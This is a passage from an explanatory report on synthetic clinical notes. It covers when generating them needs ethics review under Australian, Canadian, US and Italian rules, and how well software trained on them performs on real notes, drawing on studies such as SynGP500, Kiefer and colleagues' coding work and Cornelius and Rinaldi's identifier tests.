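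SynGP500 looks like mock data on this definition, but language models make the boundary less clear. The framework applies when the input is real information about individuals taken from public websites, and GPT-5 probably learned from many web pages that mention real people. Read literally, the framework might then cover everything the model writes, including a note about an invented tiler. SynD is unlikely to have intended that. It is more sensible to read "input" as the data the developer supplies, and Songsiritat supplied no patient records.

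#### Notes written from memory

Doctors can also write synthetic notes themselves. A GP who invents a patient with gout will naturally draw on many patients with gout, but one who remembers a single striking case and changes only the name and age has written about a real person.

The CHEO Research Ethics Board's *Research Ethics Guidance* (2025) sets out rules for publishing real cases at the Children's Hospital of Eastern Ontario, in Ottawa. A doctor can write up as many as three patients without the board's approval if the work isn't designed to answer a research question, but must have the patients' consent to publish. A report on more than three patients is a case series, which the board counts as research and must approve. A set of 50 "fictional" notes that really described 50 disguised patients would be closer to a case series than to SynGP500. Readers couldn't easily tell the difference,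 so anyone who publishes fictional notes should explain how they invented the cases.

### Generating notes from real records

A hospital that trains a generator on discharge summaries is using patients' information, even though the patients in the generated notes are fictional.

Australian rules can require ethics review at this stage. According to a summary of the National Statement by the Aboriginal Health and Medical Research Council of New South Wales (AHMRC, 2025), researchers who want to use personal information without consent need a waiver from a suitable ethics committee. An institution can't exempt the project from review.

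Ontario's health privacy law is similar. As the CHEO Research Ethics Board describes it, researchers may use identifiable health information without consent only if an ethics board has approved their plan. The board must decide that:

- the research can't be done without the information
- the information is necessary for the research
- the researchers will protect it and limit how they use and disclose it
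- the public interest in the research outweighs the intrusion on privacy

American rules depend more on who does the work. Hospital staff who train a generator on named patients' notes for research are using identifiable private information, so the Common Rule applies. A university team that trains one on MIMIC's de-identified notes may not be doing human-subjects research, but the Boston hospital's ethics committee had already approved the sharing of MIMIC.

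#### Two projects that went to a committee

Humanitas, a research hospital near Milan, is generating synthetic data from the records of patients with any of six conditions, including breast cancer, Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes. It wants to find out whether the data can partly replace real records in research. Humanitas' *Foglio Informativo per il paziente* (2025), an information sheet for patients, reports that a regional ethics committee gave the study a favourable opinion.

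The hospital did not ask patients for specific consent. It relies on a provision of Italian law that treats medical care at designated research hospitals as also serving research. Patients can read the sheet, ask for copies of their data and use an online form to opt out of unfinished projects. This arrangement is looser than the explicit consent that Hahn describes for sharing German notes outside the hospital, although both countries apply the GDPR.

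The sheet is less clear about anonymity. In one place, it says that all the data is completely anonymous before use and that no key exists for linking it back to patients. In another, it says that each patient has a code, which authorised study staff can link to the patient's name. The two statements can't both be true of the same data at the same time. Data with such a code is not anonymous to the staff who can look up the names, and the GDPR would normally treat it as personal data. The sheet may be describing different stages of the work, but patients could not tell from reading it whether that is so.

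*Bridging Gaps in Standards for the Secondary Use of Health Data* describes tests of data-handling software that used only synthetic records from the public health service in Andalusia, Spain. Generating those records, however, involved an application under the region's ethics rules and a request to waive patients' consent.

#### Work that isn't research

Some hospitals and companies use real records without ethics approval because they are not doing research. The CHEO Research Ethics Board, for example, does not review quality assurance. Quality assurance may use the same methods as research, but its purpose is to improve how the hospital works rather than to answer a scientific question.

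A hospital that trains a generator on its notes to test a new records system might reasonably call this quality improvement. If the same staff used the generator to publish a paper on synthetic notes, that would be research and would probably need approval. A company could likewise call its work product development and never approach an ethics committee.

The same would apply if the hospital tested the system on real notes, so this does not depend on the patients in the output being fictional. Privacy law also applies, so a project that needs no ethics approval may still need a lawful basis for using the records.

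### Hospitals that waived review

In September 2025, Nature reported that four institutions had waived ethics review for research using synthetic data: Humanitas, CHEO, the Ottawa Hospital and Washington University in St. Louis. In all four cases the data was made from real patients' records, so the argument for SynGP500 does not apply. Their case for waiving review depends on the synthetic data no longer containing information about any particular person.

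#### Washington University

Washington University has explained its reasoning most clearly. Its researchers use software from the company MDClone, which turns patients' records into a table of simulated patients with similar overall characteristics. According to WashU's *MDClone 101*, a notice for a training session, the output contains no protected health information, so using it is not research with human participants. Researchers can therefore explore the data before they have ethics approval. Randi Foraker, who helped to evaluate the system, also said in Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University informatics researchers describe value of synthetic data* that the data "no longer constitute human subjects data".

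Researchers have a strong practical incentive to use synthetic data. Washington University offers unlimited free downloads of it, according to the university's *Levels of MDClone Data Accessibility and Pricing*. For most requests for the real structured data behind it, the university estimates a wait of one to three weeks and a cost of about $150. Real notes or scans usually take seven to ten weeks and cost between $750 and $1,500. Researchers need ethics approval for both kinds of real data.

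The waiver makes sense under the Common Rule if the researcher cannot identify anyone from the synthetic data, and this has to be shown for the data in question. *Synthetic data mimics real health-care data without patient-privacy concerns* (Strait, 2021), an article from the university, says there is "no way to tie any synthetic data back to real people". Failed attacks alone could not prove such a strong claim.

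#### The Ottawa Hospital

The Ottawa Hospital also uses MDClone. In an article by The Ottawa Hospital (2023), Alan Forster, then a vice-president, described the output as made-up data about made-up people and said "you don't have to worry about privacy". The hospital had trained 250 people to use the system by July 2023.

Deanna Rothwell, its director of analytics, described a more limited role for the synthetic data. Researchers can use it to check whether a study is feasible and plan the analysis while an ethics board considers their application for the real records. They may have finished designing the study by the time approval arrives, but the board still reviews the study that produces the final results.

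#### CHEO

The CHEO Research Ethics Board's guidance exempts research from review if it relies only on anonymous information and doesn't produce anything that identifies people. This general exemption could support a waiver.

Synthetic data made from real records less clearly qualifies for the exemption, which mentions only anonymous information. The board defines anonymous information as information that never had identifiers attached, and calls it "anonymized" if somebody has permanently removed them. Whether the synthetic data counts as anonymous depends on whether one considers the simulated patients, who never had names, or the real patients whose records shaped the simulation. Either way, the definition requires a low risk of identifying anyone, and somebody has to assess that risk. The board advises researchers to ask when they are unsure whether the guidelines apply.

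Asking early is important because Canadian ethics boards do not approve research retrospectively. A researcher who wrongly assumes a dataset is exempt can't fix the mistake by applying after the work is finished.

#### Humanitas

Humanitas did submit the generation of its synthetic data to an ethics committee, according to the patient information sheet, which dates from two months after Nature's report. Later users of the data could still have a waiver, because the committee can examine how the hospital will handle its records and those users can then work with the synthetic data without a new application.

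This division seems reasonable, because the main risks to patients arise when the hospital handles their records and decides what to release. Asking each of 50 later users to justify reading the synthetic notes would protect nobody if the notes are safe, and 50 separate committees are unlikely to discover from an application form that they are unsafe. The review before release matters most, and it needs to include some testing of the data.

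#### Was any of the data text?

Most of this synthetic data seems to have been tables. Washington University puts only structured data into MDClone and specifically excludes notes and images. An earlier Humanitas project, described in *Synthetic Data Generation by Artificial Intelligence to Accelerate Research and Precision Medicine*, used clinical features, genetic data, treatments and outcomes from 7,133 patients with blood cancers or related disorders. The newer Humanitas study lists histology reports, which describe tissue under a microscope, among its sources, but it converts the data to a standard format, so the reports may end up as entries in a table.

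The Ottawa Hospital loaded information from its data warehouse into MDClone. The warehouse includes clinical notes, but the hospital's article does not specify whether the notes were loaded. CHEO's general guidance does not answer this question for its own synthetic data.

These waivers are therefore weak precedents for synthetic notes, and an institution that waives review for synthetic tables should not automatically extend the waiver to text. A data manager can decide which columns a table includes and how precise the ages are, but a generator trained on notes can reproduce a name, an unusual accident or a whole sentence, as the attacks on such models have shown.

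### What a conditional waiver could look like

SynD's draft framework offers a more cautious approach than a blanket waiver. An organisation has to complete five steps in order:

1. Assess what the synthetic data is for.
2. Assess and prepare the source data.
3. Generate the synthetic data.
4. Assess and manage the risk that someone could identify a patient from it.
5. Manage any privacy risk that remains, for example by controlling who has access.

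Under the framework, a project that fails one step can't continue to the next. The rules protect living patients and also dead ones, whom the Common Rule leaves out.

If the risk of identification is very low, SynD considers the output no longer personal information. Researchers then don't need an ethics committee to waive patients' consent before they use it. They may still have to go through their institution's ethics process, though possibly a shorter one for low-risk research. SynD distinguishes waiving consent from waiving review, which people often confuse. A committee can excuse researchers from asking patients for permission and still review their plans.

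The organisation may need separate approval if the risk remains too high, or if it plans to give real records to an outside team to generate the synthetic ones. SynD also suggests that an ethics committee could approve certain types of research on a synthetic dataset in advance. Researchers would then avoid most of the delay without each having to decide whether the rules apply.

The framework is still a draft and was written mainly for tables. For example, its scale for comparing types of synthetic data refers specifically to tabular datasets. A hospital applying it to notes would have to choose tests suited to text, such as searching for copied passages and planting made-up records.

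### Objections to skipping review

#### Patients never agreed to it

*Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS* points out that patients whose records are used to build a generator may never have agreed to this, or to later uses such as training commercial software. The paper discusses the European Health Data Space (EHDS), an EU scheme for reusing health records. A woman who was happy for her hospital to study her cancer treatment might object to a company using a model of her notes to develop a product. Her objection would stand even if nobody could identify her, because it concerns how others use her information.

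One reply is that health research often goes ahead without consent, for good reasons. The Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario has described consent bias, in which people who agree to share their records differ from those who refuse, so a dataset limited to those who agree gives a distorted picture. Contacting 100,000 former patients may also be impossible, and some will have died.

These are good reasons for not asking every patient, but they don't justify skipping review of that decision. Under the Canadian rules that the CHEO Research Ethics Board follows, researchers who want to use identifiable records without consent must show that they need identifiable information, that the use is unlikely to harm patients and that asking for consent is impracticable, which means more than inconvenient. They must also respect patients' known preferences. A hospital that generated synthetic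 notes without review would skip these checks, including the check for patients who had already said no.

The commissioner's office also acknowledged that ethics review can be frustrating. Researchers may have to coordinate several boards in different places, many of which lack the time or staff to give a thorough answer quickly. Synthetic data is attractive partly because it could let researchers avoid this process. But if the boards are slow, it is probably better to improve them or let one board act for several, since delays don't change the patients' interests.

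The objection has little force against SynGP500 because Songsiritat used no patient's record and so had no patient to ask. Another possible objection, that people never agreed to have their writing used to train GPT-5, applies to everything the model produces, and an ethics committee reviewing a set of GP notes could do nothing about it.

#### Groups can suffer harm even if nobody is identifiable

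Suppose a language model generates 500 notes in which Aboriginal patients miss appointments far more often than other patients in similar circumstances. No real patient is identifiable, but software trained on the notes might predict that Aboriginal patients won't attend and give them fewer follow-up appointments. This would harm people who had no connection with the dataset.

The example is hypothetical, but SynGP500 includes consultations at Aboriginal health services. AHMRC argues that researchers must consider risks to Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Peoples collectively as well as to individuals. Its concerns include damage to a community's reputation, inadequate consultation and disregard for the community's authority over data about it. On this view, an ethics review that covers only the risk of identifying a patient will miss some of the most important risks.

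Supporters of release without approval can reply that ethics review was never meant to control everything people write about a group. Textbooks and television dramas can also spread stereotypes, and they don't need a committee's permission. The US Common Rule directs review boards not to count the possible long-term effects of applying research findings, such as effects on public policy, among the risks they assess. An American board might therefore have ignored the problem even if it had reviewed the dataset.

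This reply is weaker in Australia, where the National Statement has a separate chapter on research with Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people and communities. The Statement also defines human research to include research "about people". Generating a fictional note about an Aboriginal patient probably doesn't qualify, because the patient isn't real. But a researcher who used the notes to draw conclusions about Aboriginal patients' health would be making claims about real people, and would find it hard to justify not consulting any of them. The conclusions would also be worthless as evidence, because the notes contain only what a model wrote.

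Even when the law doesn't require consultation, a developer could ask staff and patients at an Aboriginal health service to read the relevant notes before release. These readers might notice a stereotype that a single GP and a language model had both missed.

#### Nobody checks for bias

Synthetic data can also distort the relationships between patients' characteristics. A generator might link an illness to older women from one ethnic group when no such link exists in the source records, or lose a link that does exist. Protecting privacy requires some distortion of this kind. If no committee reviews the data, perhaps nobody outside the team will ask which groups it misrepresents.

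However, an ethics committee may not be the right body to find such errors. Its members usually read a description of a project, but they would have to examine hundreds of notes to detect a pattern like the one with missed appointments. Open release may help more, because anyone can download SynGP500 and count how it describes different groups, whereas only approved users can do this with MIMIC. Real records also contain biases, and restricting access makes those biases harder to find.

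However, open access helps only if someone does the checking. *Synthetic Health Data*, an article on the ethics of the field, argues that developers usually use synthetic data to "take the people out" of a dataset, when it is sometimes better to "bring people back in". Its proposals include having researchers and the people the data represents help build and evaluate datasets, and creating institutions that can hold developers to account.

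A developer who generates notes from scratch can do much to address bias without formal ethics approval. The developer can publish the prompts and sources, label every note as synthetic, report how often different groups appear, and invite outsiders to review a sample. These measures address bias more directly than a committee's approval would. For notes generated from real records, they should be used in addition to ethics review, because they don't protect the patients whose records the generator used.

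### Licences and access agreements

A researcher who doesn't need ethics approval may still need permission from whoever controls the data. Songsiritat released SynGP500 under the Creative Commons licence CC BY-NC-SA 4.0. The licence lets people copy and alter the notes if they credit the source, avoid commercial use and release any altered version they share under the same terms. A company can't put the notes into a product without separate permission, even though the patients are fictional and no ethics committee is involved. It is less clear whether a model trained on the notes counts as an altered version of them.

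Access to synthetic notes can also be restricted because of the data used to make them. GPT-3.5 generated one set of discharge summaries from lists of diagnosis codes belonging to patients in MIMIC-IV. The model wasn't given the patients' notes, but each list of codes came from a real patient. The summaries are available only to people who hold a certificate in research training, a restriction consistent with MIMIC-IV's guidelines on derived datasets.

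The certificate shows that the reader has taken a course on research with people. It is not ethics approval, because no committee has to judge what the reader plans to do with the summaries. Strait describes a similar arrangement at Washington University, where researchers who use the synthetic data without ethics approval must still complete training and sign an agreement to use it responsibly and only for scientific research.

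Such agreements provide some protection that anonymity tests can't. If a real name remains in the notes, a trained user who has signed an agreement is more likely to report it than to post it online, and the institution knows who has copies. If the notes are a public download, the developer can correct the file but can't recall existing copies. Open release is therefore easiest to justify for notes like SynGP500, where a match with a real patient would be a coincidence. A hospital that releases notes generated from its own records has good reason to keep a list of who has them.

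## Do models trained on synthetic notes work on real ones?

Models trained on synthetic notes usually perform worse on real notes than models trained on real ones. The loss ranges from a few points to almost all of the model's performance, depending on the task and the method used to generate the notes. Many published studies provide no direct evidence on this question because they test their models only on more synthetic text.

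### Four experiments

Suppose a team wants software that finds drug names in discharge summaries. It has synthetic summaries and perhaps some real ones. It can train and test the software in four main ways:

| Training notes | Test notes | What the score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | Synthetic | Whether the software can learn the patterns in the synthetic notes |
| Synthetic | Real | How well that learning carries over to real notes |
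| Real and synthetic | Real | Whether adding synthetic notes helps, if a real-data baseline exists |
| Real | Real | What the same software achieves with real notes (the real-data baseline) |

A synthetic test set has the same quirks as the synthetic training set. If the generator nearly always writes "the patient was commenced on" before a drug name, the software can learn to label whatever follows that phrase as a drug. It will do very well on other notes from the same generator and miss "started amox" in a real one. The F1 of 0.96 for breathlessness in SimSUM came from this kind of test, so it measures only how well a simple program detects that symptom in GPT-4o's notes.

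Testing on real notes solves that problem, but the score means little by itself. An F1 of 0.70 would be impressive if the same software scored 0.72 after training on real notes, but poor if it scored 0.95. To show that synthetic notes can replace real ones, a team needs to test on real notes and compare the score with a baseline trained on real notes. That baseline must also be fair. In Meoni and colleagues' experiment, most of the synthetic documents' lead over real ones disappeared once the team repeated the real documents to match the size of the synthetic set.

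Teams without real notes sometimes test their software on notes from a different generator, or on fictional notes that people wrote. These tests can reveal when the software has learned only the patterns in one model's text, but they don't show how well it would work on real patients' records.

*Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) argues for comparing models trained and tested on real notes with models trained and tested on versions of those notes reworded by language models. Its main comparison leaves out training on synthetic notes and testing on real ones, because differences in writing style could distort the result. This makes sense for checking whether rewording preserves the medical information. But hospital software has to read what doctors type, so for most purposes it needs to handle their writing style too. The exception would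 be a hospital that reworded every new note before the software read it.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose ten real notes contain 20 patients' names. A program flags 16 phrases, of which 12 are names and four are not.

- Precision is the share of flagged phrases that are correct: 12/16 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of the names that the program found: 12/20 = 0.60.
- F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.60 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

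A program needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. If it flagged every word in the notes, its recall would be perfect, but its precision, and so its F1, would be close to zero. F1 gives the two equal weight, which doesn't always suit medicine. In de-identification, for example, a missed name is much worse than a needless deletion.

Researchers can calculate an overall F1 score across many categories in two ways. Micro-F1 pools all the decisions, so common categories dominate. Macro-F1 is the plain average of each category's F1, so a disease with five cases counts as much as one with 5,000.

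Macro-F1 is useful when the rare category matters most. If ten of 100 patients' questions are urgent and a program labels all 100 as routine, it is right 90% of the time. Its F1 is about 0.95 for routine questions and 0 for urgent ones, so its macro-F1 is only about 0.47.

### Finding identifiers

Developers of de-identification software need example notes with the names and addresses left in, which are the riskiest notes for hospitals to share. Synthetic notes with fictional names seem like an ideal substitute. In *Measuring the gap*, Cornelius and Rinaldi (2026) tested how well they work.

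Cornelius and Rinaldi had five fairly small language models write medical fragments of two or three sentences from scratch, with the identifiers marked. A somewhat larger model scored each fragment from 1 to 5. Fragments with good scores served as examples in the prompts for the next round, and the process ran for 30 rounds. They made separate sets for people's names, dates, addresses and contact details, and trained two small language models to find each kind of identifier.

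They tested these models on the real notes in the 2014 i2b2 set. For comparison, they trained the same models on real legal texts and on Ai4Privacy, a large synthetic collection whose makers have not released their method. The table shows average F1 scores for the largest training set of each kind:

| Identifier | Trained on fragments, tested on fragments | Trained on fragments, tested on i2b2 | Trained on Ai4Privacy, tested on i2b2 | Trained on legal texts, tested on i2b2 |
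|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 0.945 | 0.430 | 0.285 | 0.120 |
| Person | 0.875 | 0.304 | 0.644 | 0.241 |
| Contact | 0.998 | 0.103 | 0.104 | 0.000 |
| Address | 0.997 | 0.027 | 0.361 | 0.225 |

The software did very well on addresses in synthetic fragments but got almost none right in real notes, a failure that testing only on synthetic text would have missed. Strict scoring may explain part of the drop, since a model that marked only "Leeds" in "14 Mill Lane, Leeds" would get no credit. Beyond a certain point, generating more fragments didn't help much. Doubling the training set from 10,000 to 20,000 fragments raised the F1 for dates from 0.413 to 0.430 and left names at about 0.30.

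The models did much worse on real notes than on synthetic ones. The experiment did not measure how much better they would have done after training on real clinical notes, because the only real training texts were legal ones. Real text isn't automatically better for training, since the legal texts worked less well than the synthetic fragments for everything except addresses.

#### Can the loss be predicted?

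Hospitals would save a lot of work if they could tell in advance whether a synthetic dataset was likely to suit their notes. Cornelius and Rinaldi calculated 24 measures of the difference, or drift, between each training set and each test set, then checked how closely each measure tracked the loss in F1. They defined this loss as the best score from training on real text minus the average score from training on synthetic text.

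One of the best predictors was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares how often each word occurs in two collections. Let *P*(*w*) be the share of words in the training text that are the word *w*, let *Q*(*w*) be its share in the test text, and let *M*(*w*) be the average of the two. Then

JSD = ½ Σ *P*(*w*) log₂[*P*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)] + ½ Σ *Q*(*w*) log₂[*Q*(*w*)/*M*(*w*)]

where the sums run over all the words. The result is 0 if both collections use every word equally often and 1 if they have no words in common. Calculating it requires some real notes, but nobody has to mark the identifiers in them.

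Its correlation with the loss in F1 was 0.54, for both single words and pairs of words. Differences in the variety of vocabulary, reading difficulty and predictability of the text correlated almost as strongly, at 0.51 to 0.53. Capital letters, punctuation and special characters showed no clear pattern. For this task, matching the vocabulary of real notes may matter more than matching their capitalization, punctuation and special characters.

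A correlation of 0.54 is moderate and accounts for roughly 30% of the variation. Some of that variation was easy to predict because the comparison included tests on the same kind of text as the training set, where the drift and the loss are both naturally small. The correlations were stronger when Cornelius and Rinaldi compared different ways of building the training data, such as using stricter quality filters or different generators. The best predictor in that comparison was vocabulary overlap, at −0.78 (more overlap went with a smaller loss). Measures like these could help a developer choose between two versions of a dataset, but a hospital can't use them to work out what F1 to expect.

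### Assigning diagnoses

Ive, Viani and colleagues (2020) included both a real test set and a real-data baseline in an early study, *Generation and evaluation of artificial mental health records for Natural Language Processing*. They trained a generator on discharge summaries from a London mental health trust. They then gave it about three key phrases from each sentence of other real summaries, along with details such as the patient's age, gender and diagnosis. The generator used these to write a new version of each sentence.

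The team trained classifiers to recognise six diagnoses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, and tested them on real summaries. The best classifier had an average F1 of 0.48 after training on real summaries and 0.43 after training on synthetic ones. In a similar test with 13 conditions on MIMIC-III, it scored 0.46 and 0.40. Giving the generator only one key phrase per sentence lowered the scores for synthetic notes to 0.39 in the first test and 0.36 on MIMIC-III.

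Ive and colleagues suggested that outside developers could use synthetic notes to compare methods, and the hospital could then rebuild the best one with real notes and test it properly. This use is more modest than replacing real notes altogether, because the synthetic notes only have to produce the same ranking of methods as real ones. In both sets of records, the three kinds of classifier ranked in the same order whether they were trained on real or synthetic summaries. Training on the key phrases alone put the wrong classifier first both times.

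Real notes are still better training material than synthetic ones, although generators have improved. The 2020 generator wrote one sentence at a time and sometimes produced nonsense, such as a warning that a paracetamol overdose could damage a patient's shoulder (the original said liver). Current models can write a whole discharge summary without any phrases from a real one. Researchers now also use harder tests, with thousands of possible diagnoses instead of six.

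#### Thousands of codes, in two languages

In *Instruction-Tuning LLaMA for Synthetic Medical Note Generation in Swedish and English*, Kiefer, Alabi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write a discharge summary from a list of diagnoses. For English they used MIMIC-IV, which had 7,942 different diagnosis codes after filtering and nearly 16 per summary. For Swedish they used much shorter notes from a Stockholm hospital about stomach and bowel conditions, with 415 different codes and usually one per note.

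The team then gave the generator the code lists of real patients and had it write one synthetic note for each. They trained coding software on either the real or the synthetic notes and tested it on real notes that they had set aside. These are the F1 scores out of 100:

| Training set | Notes | Micro-F1, real | Micro-F1, synthetic | Macro-F1, real | Macro-F1, synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
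| English, small | 13,378 | 48.2 | 37.6 | 3.8 | 2.1 |
| English, large | 89,098 | 58.7 | 54.8 | 22.8 | 15.9 |
| Swedish, small | 47,783 | 52.4 | 45.9 | 15.0 | 8.2 |
| Swedish, large | 237,968 | 60.2 | 54.7 | 23.4 | 14.3 |

Models trained on real notes scored higher in every comparison. With more training notes, the gap in micro-F1 narrowed from 10.6 points to 3.9 in English, but only from 6.5 to 5.5 in Swedish. The gap in macro-F1 widened from 1.7 points to 6.9 in English and from 6.8 to 9.1 in Swedish. Models trained on synthetic notes therefore came closer to those trained on real notes on common diagnoses, but fell further behind on rare ones. The English gap in macro-F1 was small at first because neither model had learned much about rare diagnoses.

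The large synthetic sets did beat the small real sets on micro-F1, which allows a rough estimate of how many synthetic notes it takes to match one real note. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of notes, the 89,098 synthetic English notes did about as well as 44,000 real ones would have, and the 237,968 Swedish ones about as well as 77,000. That is about two synthetic notes for each real one in English and three in Swedish. These estimates are based on only two sizes, so they could easily be some way off.

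A hospital with only 13,378 real summaries couldn't expect to get these results by generating more, because the generator had learned from the large real set even when it wrote the small synthetic one. Outsiders are the ones who stand to gain, because a hospital with 89,098 real summaries could give them the same number of synthetic ones, and they could build better coding software with those than with a small real sample.

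It is also unclear how much of the narrowing came from size alone. The generator wrote the large synthetic set from code lists used in its training and the small set from new ones, and it may have stayed closer to real notes when the lists were familiar. The reused lists matter for privacy too, because they made copying more likely. Kiefer and colleagues found that synthetic notes shared fewer word sequences with the training notes than other real notes did, but they checked only the small sets.

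To investigate the loss, the researchers replaced random words in the small English set of real notes and retrained the software. The results were closest to those from the synthetic set when 20% of the words in every note were replaced. This suggests that the faults are spread across all the synthetic notes, so discarding a few bad ones would not fix the problem.

Medical professionals' ratings of how realistic the notes seemed were much less informative. Ten raters scored three real and three synthetic English notes from 1 to 5. The real notes did slightly better on readability (3.7 against 3.3) and medical coherence (3.5 against 3.3), but the differences were not statistically significant. The raters hardly agreed with one another, and six notes are too few to detect anything but a large difference.

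### Thirteen case studies and one real test set

*Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data*, the August 2026 survey by Alexander Apartsin and Yehudit Aperstein, includes thirteen case studies that grew out of students' course projects. They cover messages from patients, handovers between nurses, ambulance reports and other material for which the students had no labelled real data. Nearly all the case studies report results on synthetic text.

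Some scores on synthetic text are extremely high. In one project, GPT-4o-mini wrote about 3,000 simulated messages from women recovering from a caesarean, with the severity of each case fixed in the prompt. The same model, without further training, then sorted a test set of these messages by severity and achieved a macro-F1 of 0.98. But it was sorting messages it had written to match those severity levels. Real messages may be harder to sort, because a patient might play down a haemorrhage or panic about a normal scar.

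Another project simulated ambulance crews' reports to the hospital, including the errors that speech-recognition software makes. Leaving the error-filled reports out of the training set lowered macro-F1 by 6.6 points for choosing the care area and by 10.6 for choosing the specialist. Training on text with errors plausibly helps software handle such text, but the test reports were synthetic too, so it is unknown whether the benefit would extend to real radio calls.

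Apartsin and Aperstein call transfer to real communication the field's central unanswered question. Other researchers exclude this question from their studies from the start. *High-accuracy prediction of mental health scores from English BERT embeddings* describes software that estimates people's scores on mental health questionnaires from what they write about themselves. A language model wrote all the texts, so the high accuracy applies only to fictional people. The paper presents the work as method development and leaves real patients' writing to future studies.

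#### The exception

One of the thirteen projects did use a real test set. The project aimed to pick out the few questions about medicines that signal a serious risk. Two reviewers labelled 5,000 real questions from an online forum as critical or general. Because critical questions were rare, GPT-4.1 wrote extra ones for the training set, but all the test questions came from real patients.

With the synthetic questions, GPT-4.1's own macro-F1 as a classifier rose from 0.78 to 0.85. Its accuracy rose only from 0.87 to 0.89, as would be expected if most of the improvement was on the rare class.

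This is evidence that synthetic text can help with real questions, but the synthetic questions only supplemented real ones. The task also involved patients' questions, not clinical notes. The choice of classifier mattered at least as much as the extra data. Two smaller medical language models, BioBERT and BlueBERT, both reached 0.90, but the survey gives only one score for each, so it is unclear how much the synthetic questions contributed. A fuller experiment would also have tried repeating the real critical questions in the training set, which requires no new text and might have produced some of the same gain.

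### SynGP500 and the approval problem

Songsiritat tested SynGP500 with MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms in text and links them to a standard vocabulary. MedCAT started with a dictionary of 366,306 concepts and 664 common Australian medical acronyms. It then trained on the 500 notes up to four times, learning from the text around the terms, which no one had labelled.

For the test, Songsiritat wrote 19 fictional notes to represent a typical day in general practice and marked 648 terms in them. The results depend on what counts as a correct answer:

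| MedCAT must get right | F1 before training | Best F1 after training | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The words and the exact concept | 0.588 | 0.634 | 7.8% |
| The words and the type of concept | 0.598 | 0.663 | 10.8% |
| The words and an equivalent type | 0.606 | 0.695 | 14.7% |
| The words only | 0.620 | 0.729 | 17.6% |

Songsiritat emphasises the rise from 0.606 to 0.695, which is about 9 points. The 14.7% is the relative gain, (0.695 − 0.606)/0.606. Accepting an equivalent type avoids penalising MedCAT for distinctions that clinicians ignore, such as whether a rash is a "finding" or a "morphology". But it doesn't check whether MedCAT linked the term to the right disorder. If "MS" in a note meant multiple sclerosis and MedCAT linked it to mitral stenosis, a heart valve problem, the answer would still count as correct. The first row is more relevant for software that has to record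 the right diagnosis. That gain was under 5 points, and the score fell slightly after the first pass through the notes.

A GP wrote the 19 test notes, which makes the test a little stronger than one on GPT-5's own notes. But the same GP designed SynGP500 and corrected its errors, so both sets reflect one person's idea of a consultation note. Songsiritat acknowledges that fictional test notes may overestimate performance. The study had no real notes to use as a baseline. It also didn't compare SynGP500 with other training text, so MedCAT might have gained as much from 500 notes of some other kind.

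These gaps exist because SynGP500 was made without patient records. That made it easy to release, but testing whether it works as well as real records requires access to some. Every team that generates notes from scratch to avoid an approval process has the same problem, because it is less likely to have the real notes needed to check the synthetic ones.

Songsiritat plans to compare models trained on real GP notes with models trained on a larger synthetic set, using test notes marked by two people. No results had appeared by early December 2026. Another group could run a similar test sooner, because SynGP500 is free for anyone to download. A research group already approved to study real GP notes could train a model on SynGP500 and test it on those notes inside its own secure system, and only the scores would need to leave that system.

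### Which tasks transfer best

The two groups made their notes very differently, so the scores above don't show that synthetic notes are good for coding diagnoses and bad for finding identifiers. Kiefer and colleagues used a generator trained on tens of thousands of real notes, while Cornelius and Rinaldi produced fragments using small models that had no patient records to work from. Rao and colleagues also found that researchers evaluate synthetic data in such varied ways that results from different studies are hard to compare.

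Comparisons within a single study are safer. In *Measuring the gap*, dates, which take a limited number of forms, transferred best, and addresses, which vary much more, transferred worst. In the coding study, the software trained on synthetic notes came closest to the baseline on common diagnoses. Kiefer (2024), the thesis behind that study, also covers named entity recognition, which means finding and labelling particular kinds of words or phrases. Synthetic notes matched real ones on this task but fell short on coding.

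These results suggest that synthetic notes work best for finding common things that people write in predictable ways, and worst where the answer depends on rare diseases or local formats. How the notes are generated probably matters as much as the task. Identifiers are named entities too, but *Measuring the gap* found a steep drop and the thesis found none.

The smallest performance losses mostly come from notes generated from real records, such as the key-phrase notes in Sarkar and colleagues' privacy study. Evidence for notes generated from scratch is much weaker. SynGP500 has no real test set, and *Measuring the gap* has no clinical baseline.

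### Replacing real notes or adding to them

Most of the studies in Rao and colleagues' review trained models on synthetic data alone, which is the more ambitious use. Results look more promising when synthetic data is combined with real data.

Cornelius and Rinaldi trained models on mixtures of their synthetic fragments and the real legal texts. For all four kinds of identifier, models trained on mixtures that were 20% to 60% synthetic did better on unfamiliar text than models trained on the real texts alone. Above 80%, the scores stopped improving or fell. They conclude that synthetic data is most useful as an addition to real data. But the real part of the mixture was legal text, so the fragments may have helped simply because they were medical. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much a hospital would gain by adding synthetic notes to its own.

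The medication project suggests a more specific use for synthetic text, filling in rare cases. In the coding study, synthetic notes did worst on rare diagnoses, but Kiefer and colleagues' generator was imitating an archive with few examples of them. In the medication project, GPT-4.1 had instructions to write critical questions and could draw on its general knowledge of dangerous drug combinations. Requesting rare cases directly may work better than relying on a generator to learn them from the archive, provided the model knows enough about them to get the details right.

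Adding synthetic notes to real ones helps a team that can get approval for a few hundred real notes but not for 50,000. It doesn't help a team that has none. A team with a few hundred would do better to set some aside for testing than to train on all of them, because otherwise it can't tell whether the synthetic notes are improving its software or making it worse.

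## What do real notes contain that generated notes miss or distort?

Generated notes tend to include too much and explain it too clearly. Real notes contradict each other, leave out what colleagues already know, and change direction when doctors revise a diagnosis. Generated notes contain little of this, which is probably one reason software trained only on them does worse on real notes.

### Faults that clinicians noticed

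Poulett, Waterhouse and colleagues (2026), in *A Pipeline for Generating Longitudinal Synthetic Clinical Notes Using Large Language Models*, list some of the complaints that clinicians made about NHS England's synthetic hospital notes, and what the team did about them:

| Fault | Response |
|---|---|
| Notes were too wordy | Rewrote the prompts |
| Headings and structure were unrealistic | Changed the templates |
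| Some types of note were missing | Added new events to the patient's journey, each with a template |
| Some abbreviations were unrealistic | Used a language model to add them |
| Notes didn't record that warning signs of serious illness were absent | Added a step to choose the relevant signs and rule them out |
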